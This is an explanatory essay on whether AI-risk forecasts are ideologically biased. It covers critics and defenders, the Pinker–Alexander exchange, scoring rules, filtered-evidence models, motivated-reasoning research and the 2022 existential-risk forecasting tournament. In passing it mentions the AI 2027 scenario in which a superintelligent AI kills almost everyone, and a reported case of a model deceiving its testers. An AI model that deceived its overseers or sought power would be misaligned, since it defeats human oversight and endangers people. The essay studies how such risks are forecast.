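# Testing the charge of ideological bias in AI safety forecasting

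## The charge of ideological bias and the replies to it

AI safety forecasting means estimating when AI systems will gain given abilities and how likely they are to cause severe harm. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A forecast of catastrophe is usually a single probability, known in slang as p(doom), and nearly everyone in the technology industry has one. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, explains p(doom) as the probability that the machines people are now building will doom the human species. Other forecasters write dated scenarios. The best known is AI 2027, which a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

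The people who make these forecasts work at research non-profits, AI companies and universities, and on panels of experienced forecasters. Some of the most widely read are bloggers. Their audience includes legislators, regulators, charitable funders and the AI companies' own managers. The forecasts differ enormously. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that "not unreasonable" on British television. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, ranks the danger with aliens landing tomorrow in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk. Here, "worried" and "sceptical" are neutral names for forecasters towards the high and low ends of this range.

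A gap that wide raises the suspicion that something other than evidence determines the forecasts. Critics of the worried forecasters have expressed this suspicion in at least four ways, each of which proposes a different mechanism and requires different evidence to test.

### Four versions of the charge

One complaint is that the field selects its own members and cites itself. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the US House Science Committee made it in a December 2023 letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency then setting up an AI Safety Institute and planning to fund outside research. They wrote that findings in the AI safety community are "often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from revision after criticism by outside experts.

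Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, made the complaint in sociological terms. They describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge, and argue that it is sustained by "mutually reinforcing community-building and knowledge production practices". They look for those practices in four areas: web forums and career advising, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They open with the example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads its books and forums, and chooses a career to reduce the risks described there. The student ends up building language models at a company and still reads the same forums in the evening.

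Any distortion in that account would come from who joins the community, answers surveys or is hired, not from dishonest reasoning. The agreement of a hundred people who met through the same forums is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous than the agreement of a hundred strangers who reached that view separately. How much weaker is an empirical question that a description of the community's habits cannot settle. The community's separation from academia may also have had benefits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* presents it as a trade-off in which worried researchers shed "academia's baggage" and perhaps some of academia's strengths.

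The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize the probability estimates rather than the people who make them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted with a new preface in 2026, they write that the main effect of p(doom) is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". To support this, they examine the three ways a forecaster might convince a skeptic.

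The first method is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends the method even there. A Greek exit from the eurozone had no precedent, but one could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no comparisons that close, and that past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

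A forecaster could also deduce a probability from a trusted model. This works for asteroid impacts, in combination with past observations, because the system is purely physical, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, and a probability based on judgement alone may be no more than a guess. Their worry about this is political, because a government that restricts, say, the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the people burdened by the restriction, and only the forecaster can supply it.

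In the 2026 preface, they say they do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, although they think the effect is misleading. They do not object to forecasting in general either, since Narayanan advises an expert panel on AI run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Strictly speaking, their criticism is hardly a charge of bias, because the lack of a comparison group undermines a forecast of 0.1 per cent as much as one of 20 per cent. To show bias as well as false precision, a critic has to add that the guesses tend to be too high and explain why. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* suggests one explanation, a Silicon Valley culture of "unbounded thinking" in which investors fund ten near-absurd business plans in the hope that one succeeds, and colleagues trade extinction odds in the same spirit. This explanation is plausible, but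 the article gives no measurements to support it.

A harsher version holds that the forecasts serve a political or commercial end. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), in *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers*, calls worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". On this account a warning that the product might end the world doubles as an advertisement for its power. The cynical reading is a charge of strategic framing: knowingly presenting a forecast so as to move an audience, whatever one believes. The case in Prospect is subtler. There the technology companies have cultivated a myth of makers too clever for ordinary understanding, and "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". If that is right, the fault has become motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence less strictly when it supports what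 one wants to believe, usually without noticing. The difference matters for testing, since a leaked memo could expose a marketing ploy and would reveal nothing about a sincere error. (Some critics name charitable funders, above all Open Philanthropy, in place of the companies.)

Another charge is that worried forecasters hold something like a religious worldview, with premises they no longer examine. Eric Drexler, a long-standing writer on advanced technology, makes this charge from inside the field. He says that studies of AI safety have adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma", by which he means the assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. Animals descend from ancestors that had to struggle to survive and reproduce, but AI systems do not, so he thinks the resemblance needs an argument.

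The psychologist Steven Pinker made a broader complaint in 2023, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that people who discuss existential threats from AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist movement, which is devoted to clearer thinking, and the effective altruist movement, which is devoted to doing the most good. The habit is to start from a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning on them, adding one doubtful premise after another. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work, object that the other side's case keeps changing. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that they would like to engage with their critics but find "no standard argument to respond to". This objection is the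 easiest part of the worldview charge to check, because a forecaster can rebut it by naming in advance an event that would lower the forecast.

### What the accused say in reply

Kaplan told Mounk that the risk from AI is "mainly there because of science fiction". The standard reply is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Someone who first learned of asteroid strikes from a film is still right that they happen. Even if every worried forecaster had joined the field for companionship or because of novels they read as a teenager, AI could be as dangerous as they think. To refute their forecasts, a critic would still have to find a false premise or a bad inference.

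The reply that a belief's origin does not determine whether it is true is logically sound, but it defends arguments better than it defends numerical estimates. A legislator who hears "more than 10 per cent" from an Anthropic researcher usually cannot check the reasoning and takes the figure on trust, so its reliability depends on how the researcher arrived at it. If the same process would have produced much the same figure in a world where AI was safe, the figure provides almost no information about whether AI is safe. The origin of a belief therefore affects how much weight an outsider should give to a forecaster's word, but it does not settle whether AI is dangerous. Similarly, a critic who discredits a worried forecaster has not produced any evidence of safety.

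A second reply is that anyone can accuse either side of motivated reasoning. One can say that worried forecasters exaggerate because alarm gives them importance and purpose, or that sceptics deny the risk because the thought of extinction is unbearable. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten makes the second accusation, attributing the denial to a subconscious need to counter the fear that a 10 per cent chance of doom provokes. Neither accusation needs any data, and an explanation that would have fitted the opposite belief equally well is no evidence against the belief it is meant to discredit.

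Sceptics have been accused of bias too, and Pinker is the best example. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* played down existential risks. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019) accused him of "misleading rhetoric and unacceptably bad scholarship" and recommended an essay by Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres. That essay urged readers to comb the book for "perhaps intentionally concealed" errors, according to *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a post on Why Evolution Is True that sided with Pinker. A milder reader suggested in *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* that Pinker might have decided to write "something forcefully one-sided" to offset a public conversation he thought skewed. That would be well-intentioned strategic framing by a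 sceptic, but the reader offered it only as a guess, and it is no stronger evidence than similar guesses about worried forecasters.

Both sides also have interests at stake. Mechanize's founders would lose business if their critics prevailed. It is less clear whether the large AI companies benefit from the warnings, since a reputation for dangerous power may attract investors but also attracts regulators. The theory that the warnings are marketing has particular trouble explaining those that go against the interests of whoever gives them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI withheld a finished model that autumn, citing safety. People are more likely to give such warnings if they believe them, though this doesn't prove the forecasts right, and a determined cynic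 can read the withheld model as publicity. Even the Talking Points Memo writer, who distrusts the probabilities, cautioned fellow critics on the left that dismissing the warnings as a scare tactic suits their own assumptions too well.

### Pinker and Alexander

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote AI 2027. On 20 September 2026 he told Pinker on X that "you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He wrote that formal debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and that the make-up of the audience tilts the vote. If Alexander wanted a bet, he wrote, it should concern verifiable predictions.

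Alexander had also accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker answers that he has never criticised Alexander or publicly disagreed with him, that attacking an idea differs from attacking a person, and that he stands by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios. Much of this denial concerns Alexander as an individual, whereas the accusation concerned a group. Pinker had certainly written harshly about the group in 2023. Most of that passage criticises a way of arguing, which is legitimate, but the aside about membership is a remark about people. That one aside covers far less than Alexander's list, and the items about sex and lifestyle would need separate evidence.

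Alexander replied in an open letter, in which he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and conceded that he had not proposed the debate to seek truth. Their underlying disagreement is about whether intelligence can be treated as a single quantity, and a reasonable person could hold either position without bias. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He sees little sense in extrapolating "intelligence" upwards as if it were one quantity. Alexander cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which, by his account, one general factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark. He adds that each generation of models has beaten the last across the board.

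Alexander also says that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would become much more capable than it then was. The 2022 dispute was about failures such as a model's inability to count two trophies plus one. Alexander expected larger models to overcome them, Pinker guessed they wouldn't, and GPT-4 could do the sum. The 2023 example is weaker, because Pinker wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially", which is compatible with expecting substantial improvement. Pinker concedes in his September letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

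Pinker (2026) replied in kind in his second essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November. He pointed out that 2027, the year AI 2027 had presented as most likely, was about six weeks away, though he noted that the forecasters' median dates were later. He also noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction at one in five in one post and one in three in another. Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points", a line that Hollis Robbins (2026) singles out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Robbins adds that both men think the technology is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

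### From accusation to test

The useful parts of that exchange are those where each man checks the other's predictions for specific dates. Much of the rest relies on observations that are about equally likely whether or not the forecasters are biased, so they cannot count for or against the charge. A biased, worried forecaster gives a high probability of catastrophe, but so does an unbiased one who finds the arguments convincing. Worried people would also seek out each other's company whether or not they reasoned well.

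Several kinds of observation could help test the charge of bias. Over many questions, bias should make the signed error, the forecast minus the outcome, fall mostly on one side of zero. It might also show up as filtering, when a forecaster chooses which evidence to seek, publish or cite by the conclusion it supports, and so accepts weak studies with welcome conclusions while rejecting stronger ones with unwelcome conclusions. Strategic framing would create a gap between what people publish and what they bet or tell colleagues in private. Selection would create a difference between the forecasts of community members and those of equally informed outsiders who had studied the same material.

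Alexander's list of Pinker's failed predictions is the right sort of evidence, but he compiled it as Pinker's opponent, and Pinker likewise chose which of AI 2027's dates to put in his opening paragraphs. A fair test would fix the list of predictions before anyone knew the results and score both men by the same rule. For any forecaster, worried or sceptical, evidence of bias must be more likely if the charge is true than if it is false.

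## How filtering differs from honest disagreement

Any test for bias must first account for the errors and disagreements that honest people would produce anyway. We can use standard tools from forecasting research for part of this and elementary probability theory for much of the rest.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20 per cent chance and about ten happen, she is well calibrated at that level. Forecasters can easily meet this standard without being useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

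Forecasters therefore also use scores that reward confidence in the right direction. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. If she believes the chance is 30 per cent, she expects 0.21 by reporting 30 per cent and 0.25 by reporting either 10 or 50. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honest reporting gives the best expected score, as it does here. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would do best by reporting zero, with an expected penalty of 0.30 against 0.42 for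 reporting 30 per cent.

A Brier score squares each error, so it measures how wrong a forecaster was but not in which direction. The signed error, forecast minus outcome, shows the direction. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 per cent to each of ten events and two happen. Eight errors of +0.2 and two of −0.8 add up to zero. If only one event happens, the errors add up to +1, and her probabilities were on average ten percentage points too high. The sign reverses for dates. A worried forecaster who exaggerates will give probabilities of harm that are too high, which is a positive error, and arrival dates that are too early, which is a negative error.

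None of this works on the forecast people care about most, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecast. Survival is also weak evidence. Someone who puts the risk of extinction over a decade at 1 per cent gives survival a 99 per cent chance, and someone who puts it at 10 per cent gives survival a 90 per cent chance, so a safe decade favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. Forecasters therefore have to be judged on their records on smaller questions, even though a person could be right about those and wrong about catastrophe.

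### Why honest people can stay apart

In probability theory, a person's belief in a hypothesis before she sees the evidence is her prior. To get her odds after seeing the evidence, she should multiply her prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

A widening gap in percentage points between two forecasters is not a sign of bias. Two forecasters might read about the same experiment and agree that its result was three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The sceptical one starts at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, and moves to 3 to 99, about 2.9 per cent. The worried one starts at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and moves to 3 to 4, about 42.9 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, yet the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 40. The worried forecaster's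 odds are still about 25 times the sceptic's, as they were before the experiment.

More evidence of the same kind would eventually bring the two forecasters together. After three such independent results, the gap between them reaches about 66 points, but after ten, both are above 99 per cent. AI forecasters seldom have ten independent results that everyone interprets the same way. When a company reports that a model deceived its testers, one reader concludes that such models deceive easily, and another that testers can catch the deception. These readers disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is harder to judge than a difference in priors because a biased reader would also get the likelihood ratio wrong.

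The political scientist Andrew Little formalized the difficulty in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). If a researcher can observe people's affiliations and final beliefs but not their prior beliefs, then for any motivated reasoner there is an unmotivated one with different priors who would reach the same conclusions. Final beliefs alone therefore cannot show that someone's reasoning was motivated. An investigator has to measure the priors separately, change the motive while holding the evidence fixed, or examine how the evidence reached the forecaster.

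### Five items out of twenty

The two forecasters above saw the same evidence. Filtering means that forecasters no longer see the same evidence, and its effect depends on how the person presenting the evidence chose it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most worried writers on AI risk, illustrates the difference with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky writes that the right conclusion could be almost anything until the listener knows why the speaker mentioned those flips. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker mentions every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are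 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

The same reasoning applies to a briefing about AI. Suppose there are twenty pieces of evidence, such as experiments, incidents and expert judgements. Each independently has a 0.6 probability of pointing to danger if the danger is real, and 0.4 if it isn't. An advocate shows a legislator five pieces, all of which point to danger.

If the five are a random sample, each multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. All five together multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A legislator who began at 20 per cent should move to about 65 per cent.

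Suppose instead that the advocate went through all twenty, picked five that suited the case, and would have done so whether or not the danger was real. The legislator then learns only that at least five of the twenty favoured danger, which would happen 99.97 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 94.9 per cent of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so even though every statement in the briefing was true, it should raise the legislator's probability of danger only from 20 per cent to just under 21.

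If the advocate has shown every favourable item, the fifteen missing items must all favour safety. The ratio then becomes 1.5⁵ × (0.4/0.6)¹⁵, or 1.5⁻¹⁰, about 0.017, and the legislator's estimate should fall from 20 per cent to less than half of one per cent. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* reaches a similar conclusion by treating arguments as draws from a normal distribution. Someone who hears a weak argument from a source that holds back data may be right to move away from the position it supports, a reaction that others have put down to irrationality.

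Legislators rarely know which rule an advocate followed. Suppose a fairly trusting legislator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the five items are a random sample and a 10 per cent chance that the advocate picked them. The ratio then falls from 7.6 to 1.6. Even if the danger were real, an honest sampler would get five favourable items out of five only 8 per cent of the time, while a picker almost always can, so the clean sweep is itself a reason to suspect picking. A small suspicion of bias therefore removes most of the value of a one-sided presentation, including one by a sceptic who recites five embarrassing failures of AI systems. This helps to explain why both camps find the accusation so useful.

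Selected evidence is still informative when there is a lot of it. If an advocate can produce ten favourable items out of twenty, the odds rise by a factor of 3.6. If the advocate can produce fifteen, they rise by a factor of about 78, because a safe world would hardly ever contain that many. The size of the pool matters just as much. Five favourable items raise the odds by the full factor of 7.6 when the pool contains only five, but by a factor of 2.3 when they are chosen from ten and, as above, 1.05 when they are chosen from twenty.

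The model assumes that the items are independent and equally strong, but real evidence is neither. Five articles that all describe one incident count as one item. A single striking result, however, can remain strong evidence even when heavily selected. For example, each study might produce a certain finding half the time if AI were dangerous, but only once in a thousand times if it were safe. One such finding from a randomly chosen study multiplies the odds that AI is dangerous by 500. If an advocate searched twenty studies for it, it still multiplies them by about 50. The complaint of cherry-picking is therefore much stronger against a collection of weak indications than against one result that would be astonishing if AI were safe.

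### What an audience can demand

Economists have asked whether a sensible audience can force an interested party to reveal everything. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who wants a customer to buy as much as possible. The salesman has a fixed number of facts about the product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Milgrom proved that if the customer can detect when the salesman is withholding a fact, the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase.

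The salesman can always show all his facts, so he will never settle for a report that leaves the customer with a lower estimate of quality than the facts would. But a customer who understands his motives forms estimates that are right on average. If some reports left her estimate too high, others would have to leave it too low, and the salesman never makes those. Her estimates must therefore always match the facts. She achieves this by "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever he leaves out is as bad as it could be. The legislator who treats fifteen missing items as evidence of safety is reasoning in much the same way.

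This result holds only if the customer can check the salesman's claim that he has reported everything he knows. Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has seen. Newspaper articles and committee hearings have this sort of limit, as does the case of five items picked from twenty. Milgrom left open what happens when the customer doesn't know how many facts the salesman has.

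That unexplored case is the usual one in AI, where an outsider reading a company's safety results or a campaigner's dossier of incidents normally doesn't know how many tests or incidents the author looked at. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies a related problem, in which the audience is unsure what the speaker knows. It shows that truth-telling is then no longer an equilibrium, meaning that a speaker can gain by departing from it. It also identifies conditions under which an audience should prefer the more expert speaker, however far that speaker's interests diverge from the audience's. A legislator may therefore have reason to listen to a company researcher with a stake in the outcome rather than a disinterested amateur.

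Another remedy is to hear both sides. Courts rely on it, and Yudkowsky thinks that in a simple two-way dispute a pair of opposed advocates is almost as good as one honest investigator. In the twenty-item model this is true if each advocate can present everything favourable to their side, since the legislator can then count the items. It fails if each may present only five. Because the model is symmetric, the probability that each side has at least five items is the same whether or not the danger is real, about 95 per cent. When both advocates present five, the likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the legislator learns nothing. This gives some support to Pinker's objection to a formal debate with Alexander, although a long written exchange would be less restrictive.

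A source's interest in the outcome is not enough reason to ignore its argument. Yudkowsky warns against doing so in the version of the essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects his writing. He observes that a person irritated by an opposing argument usually knows the subject already and has heard the best arguments for her own side. She therefore learns nothing new when her opponent omits them, and the opponent's facts remain facts. The warning matters most for veteran partisans, who are well placed to spot filtering in others and have the least excuse for using it as a reason not to reply.

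### Searching longer on one side

*The Bottom Line*, the essay before Yudkowsky's coin example, contrasts two people asked which of two boxes contains a diamond. A curious inquirer examines both boxes and then writes down a probability. A clever arguer works for whichever owner pays more, writes the conclusion first and collects reasons afterwards, so the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. Filtered evidence can also come from people who are not like the clever arguer, though it is natural to assume otherwise.

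In a January 2023 essay on his own scepticism about existential risk from AI, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that a community can produce a lopsided set of arguments without anyone filtering them. Intelligent people had spent years developing arguments that advanced AI would be catastrophic, and no community of similar size had put the same effort into the arguments against. Even if each person reported everything they found, favourable or not, the published arguments would still be lopsided, because people are more likely to find arguments they are looking for.

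The twenty-item model shows roughly how large the distortion could be. Suppose the danger is not real, and that eight of the twenty possible arguments favour it while twelve count against it. Suppose also that researchers have looked hard enough to find nine in ten of the arguments for danger but only three in ten of those against. A newcomer would find about seven arguments for danger and four against. If she treated them as a random sample, she would multiply her odds of danger by 1.5³, or about 3.4, even though the danger doesn't exist. If she knew the two search rates and the size of the pool, which she doesn't, she could allow for the nine arguments nobody had found. She would then multiply her odds by about 0.22, which correctly favours safety.

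Sempere's argument is plausible as a description of the early literature, but it leaves open how large the imbalance was. People who conclude that AI is dangerous tend to work on the problem, while people who find the idea silly work on other things, so the worried side would attract more search effort even if it were entirely right. The imbalance has probably shrunk since Sempere wrote, because sceptics such as Narayanan, Kapoor and the founders of Mechanize now publish at length, and AI companies have the money and motive to look for reasons their products are safe. One could measure the remaining imbalance by paying capable people to search for sceptical arguments. If they kept finding good new ones, the existing stock was lopsided, but if they mostly rediscovered old ones, there are few good counterarguments to find.

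### One-sided errors that are rational

Errors that fall mostly on one side are a sign of bias only if the forecaster was trying to be right on average, and there are sensible reasons to have a different goal.

Suppose a forecaster must publish a single date for the arrival of a dangerous AI system, and each year the warning is late does three times as much damage as each year it is early. Moving the date slightly later adds three units of damage if the system arrives before that date and removes one if it arrives afterwards. The best date is therefore the one at which three times the probability of an earlier arrival equals the probability of a later one, which makes the probability of an earlier arrival one-quarter. She should report the 25th percentile of her distribution, the date by which she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the system will have arrived. Elliott, Komunjer and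 Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, derive the general rule that the ratio of the two rates of damage determines the percentile.

A forecaster might give a 25 per cent chance that an AI capability arrives by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2036, but publish 2030 because she thinks a late warning does three times as much harm as a false alarm. If her probabilities are calibrated, about three in four dates she chooses this way will be too early, and a critic who checks twenty of them will find about fifteen errors in the same direction. A sceptic who thinks false alarms do three times as much harm as late warnings would publish the 75th percentile, and those dates would be too late just as often.

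Economic forecasters show the same pattern. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is a quarterly poll of economists in the United States. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examined the 108 participants who had answered in at least 20 quarters. Of these, 90 had predicted too little growth in national output on average. A conventional test found statistically significant bias in 29 of the 108, when chance alone would produce about five. Once the test allowed forecasters to weigh over-prediction and under-prediction differently, the share who failed it fell to roughly what chance would produce, and a modest difference in weight was enough to explain the errors.

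This defence could excuse almost anyone, so it needs limits. Elliott and colleagues caution that their own test is weak when each forecaster has made few predictions, so passing it does not prove that a forecaster is rational. They also show that a forecaster who uses information inefficiently can still pass the conventional test if unequal losses from over- and under-prediction offset the inefficiency. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, applied the method to successive periods of the survey and of the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, and found that the size and direction of the implied asymmetry changed over time. Some of those changes may reflect real changes in how much each kind of error mattered. But unequal losses do not explain a forecaster's errors if the forecaster invokes them after every miss, in whichever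 direction suits.

For AI timelines, a simple way to remove the excuse is to ask for a whole probability distribution, or at least the median. If an error in one direction would do more harm than an error in the other, that affects which single date it is wise to publish, but not what the forecaster believes. It should be considered when deciding when to act. A worried forecaster who publishes the 25th percentile and labels it as such has misled nobody. If she knows that readers will take it for her median and says nothing, she is using strategic framing, however good her reasons.

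### Evidence that motives affect reasoning

In motivated reasoning, people persuade themselves. Psychologists have found it at several stages of thinking. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart and colleagues, 2009) pooled experiments in which people chose what to read, and found that the odds of choosing congenial material were nearly twice those of choosing uncongenial material. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) asked students to set their feelings aside and rate political arguments. Those with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on the arguments they opposed, and used most of the extra time to find fault with them, which their knowledge helped them do.

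Honest disagreement could account for part of this. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, as a chemist would be of a report that lead had turned into gold. Better experiments separate what people want to be true from what they already believe. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) gave participants a puzzle in which they tested a rule by choosing which of four cards to turn over. Solving it requires looking for cards that could break the rule. Only about 15 per cent of participants solved it ordinarily, but about half did when the rule implied that they might die early. Participants could look for contrary evidence, and more of them did when they wanted the rule to be false. *Of Preferences and Priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) measured people's prior beliefs directly and found that political preferences had a separate effect on how harshly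 they judged a study's methods.

These experiments show that the mechanism exists in ordinary people. They give only a rough idea of how strong it is among AI forecasters, who have thought about their subject for years and often know this literature. Knowing about a bias may prompt some of them to correct for it, but intelligence and expertise do not seem to protect reliably against it. The direction of any bias is also uncertain.

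### Which signs separate the explanations

Several of the four explanations for one-sided forecasts may be true of the same person. The table lists what we would expect to observe under each, for both worried and sceptical forecasters. A forecaster's revisions provide another check, because an honest forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. Long runs of errors on related questions should be interpreted cautiously, because a single honest mistake, such as one about the pace of computing, could push all of them the same way.

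| Observation | Honest disagreement | Motivated reasoning | Strategic framing | Selection effects | Same prediction from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between camps widens as both see the same evidence | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | All four |
| Single published dates are mostly too early, or mostly too late | Possible, if errors have unequal costs | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the group's average | All four |
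| Probabilities are too high, or too low, across many unrelated questions | No | Yes | Yes, in published figures | Yes, in the group's average | All except honest disagreement |
| Private bets differ from public forecasts | No | No, the belief is sincere | Yes | No | All except strategic framing |
| The forecaster judges studies more harshly when the result is unwelcome | Only as far as prior beliefs justify | Yes, beyond what prior beliefs justify | In public only | Only as far as prior beliefs justify | Honest disagreement and selection effects |
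| The forecast changes when the rewards change and the evidence doesn't | No | Yes, usually without noticing | Yes, deliberately | No | Motivated reasoning and strategic framing |
| Community members differ from outsiders who studied the same material | Possible, in no particular direction | Yes, if the community rewards one answer | Yes, in public | Yes | All except honest disagreement, if the difference is consistent |
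| A report omits strong contrary evidence | No | Yes, because the author judged it weak | Yes, knowingly | Yes, because nobody had looked for it | All except honest disagreement |

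## Forecasting tournaments and the records of worried and sceptical forecasters

Several of those comparisons require worried and sceptical forecasters to answer the same questions, in advance and under the same rules. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Philip Tetlock co-founded, has arranged this repeatedly since 2022, and the outcomes of some of its questions are now known.

### The 2022 tournament

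The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on questions that resolve within about two years. The others were experts in fields related to existential risk, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts made in 2022, so it needed something it could score sooner. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate predictions and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For distant questions, the institute experimented with bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, a skill it calls intersubjective accuracy.

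The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others.

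The participants who best predicted others' forecasts, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so those who hold the most common view will look good at predicting everyone else's. A sceptic therefore can't safely conclude from this result that the better forecasters were less worried. It does suggest that some worried participants overestimated how many people shared their worry, which could easily happen in a community whose members mostly talk to each other.

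According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was also supposed to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill until the two groups converged on good predictions, but they didn't converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians patiently weighing the evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation on questions too far in the future for a wrong answer to embarrass them.

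A more mundane explanation is that the participants hardly talked. Several described the tournament in comments under the institute's announcement. The discussion took place in written threads, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had lost track of the original reasoning. The same person never developed a connection with their team, which had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous. Another participant suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Four months of discussion under these conditions is a poor test of whether worried and sceptical people can persuade each other.

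The make-up of the expert group matters too. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked applicants to start by answering questions about their views on existential risk. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51 per cent of the experts then dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The commenter suggested that the experts who stayed might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that the world may end this century.

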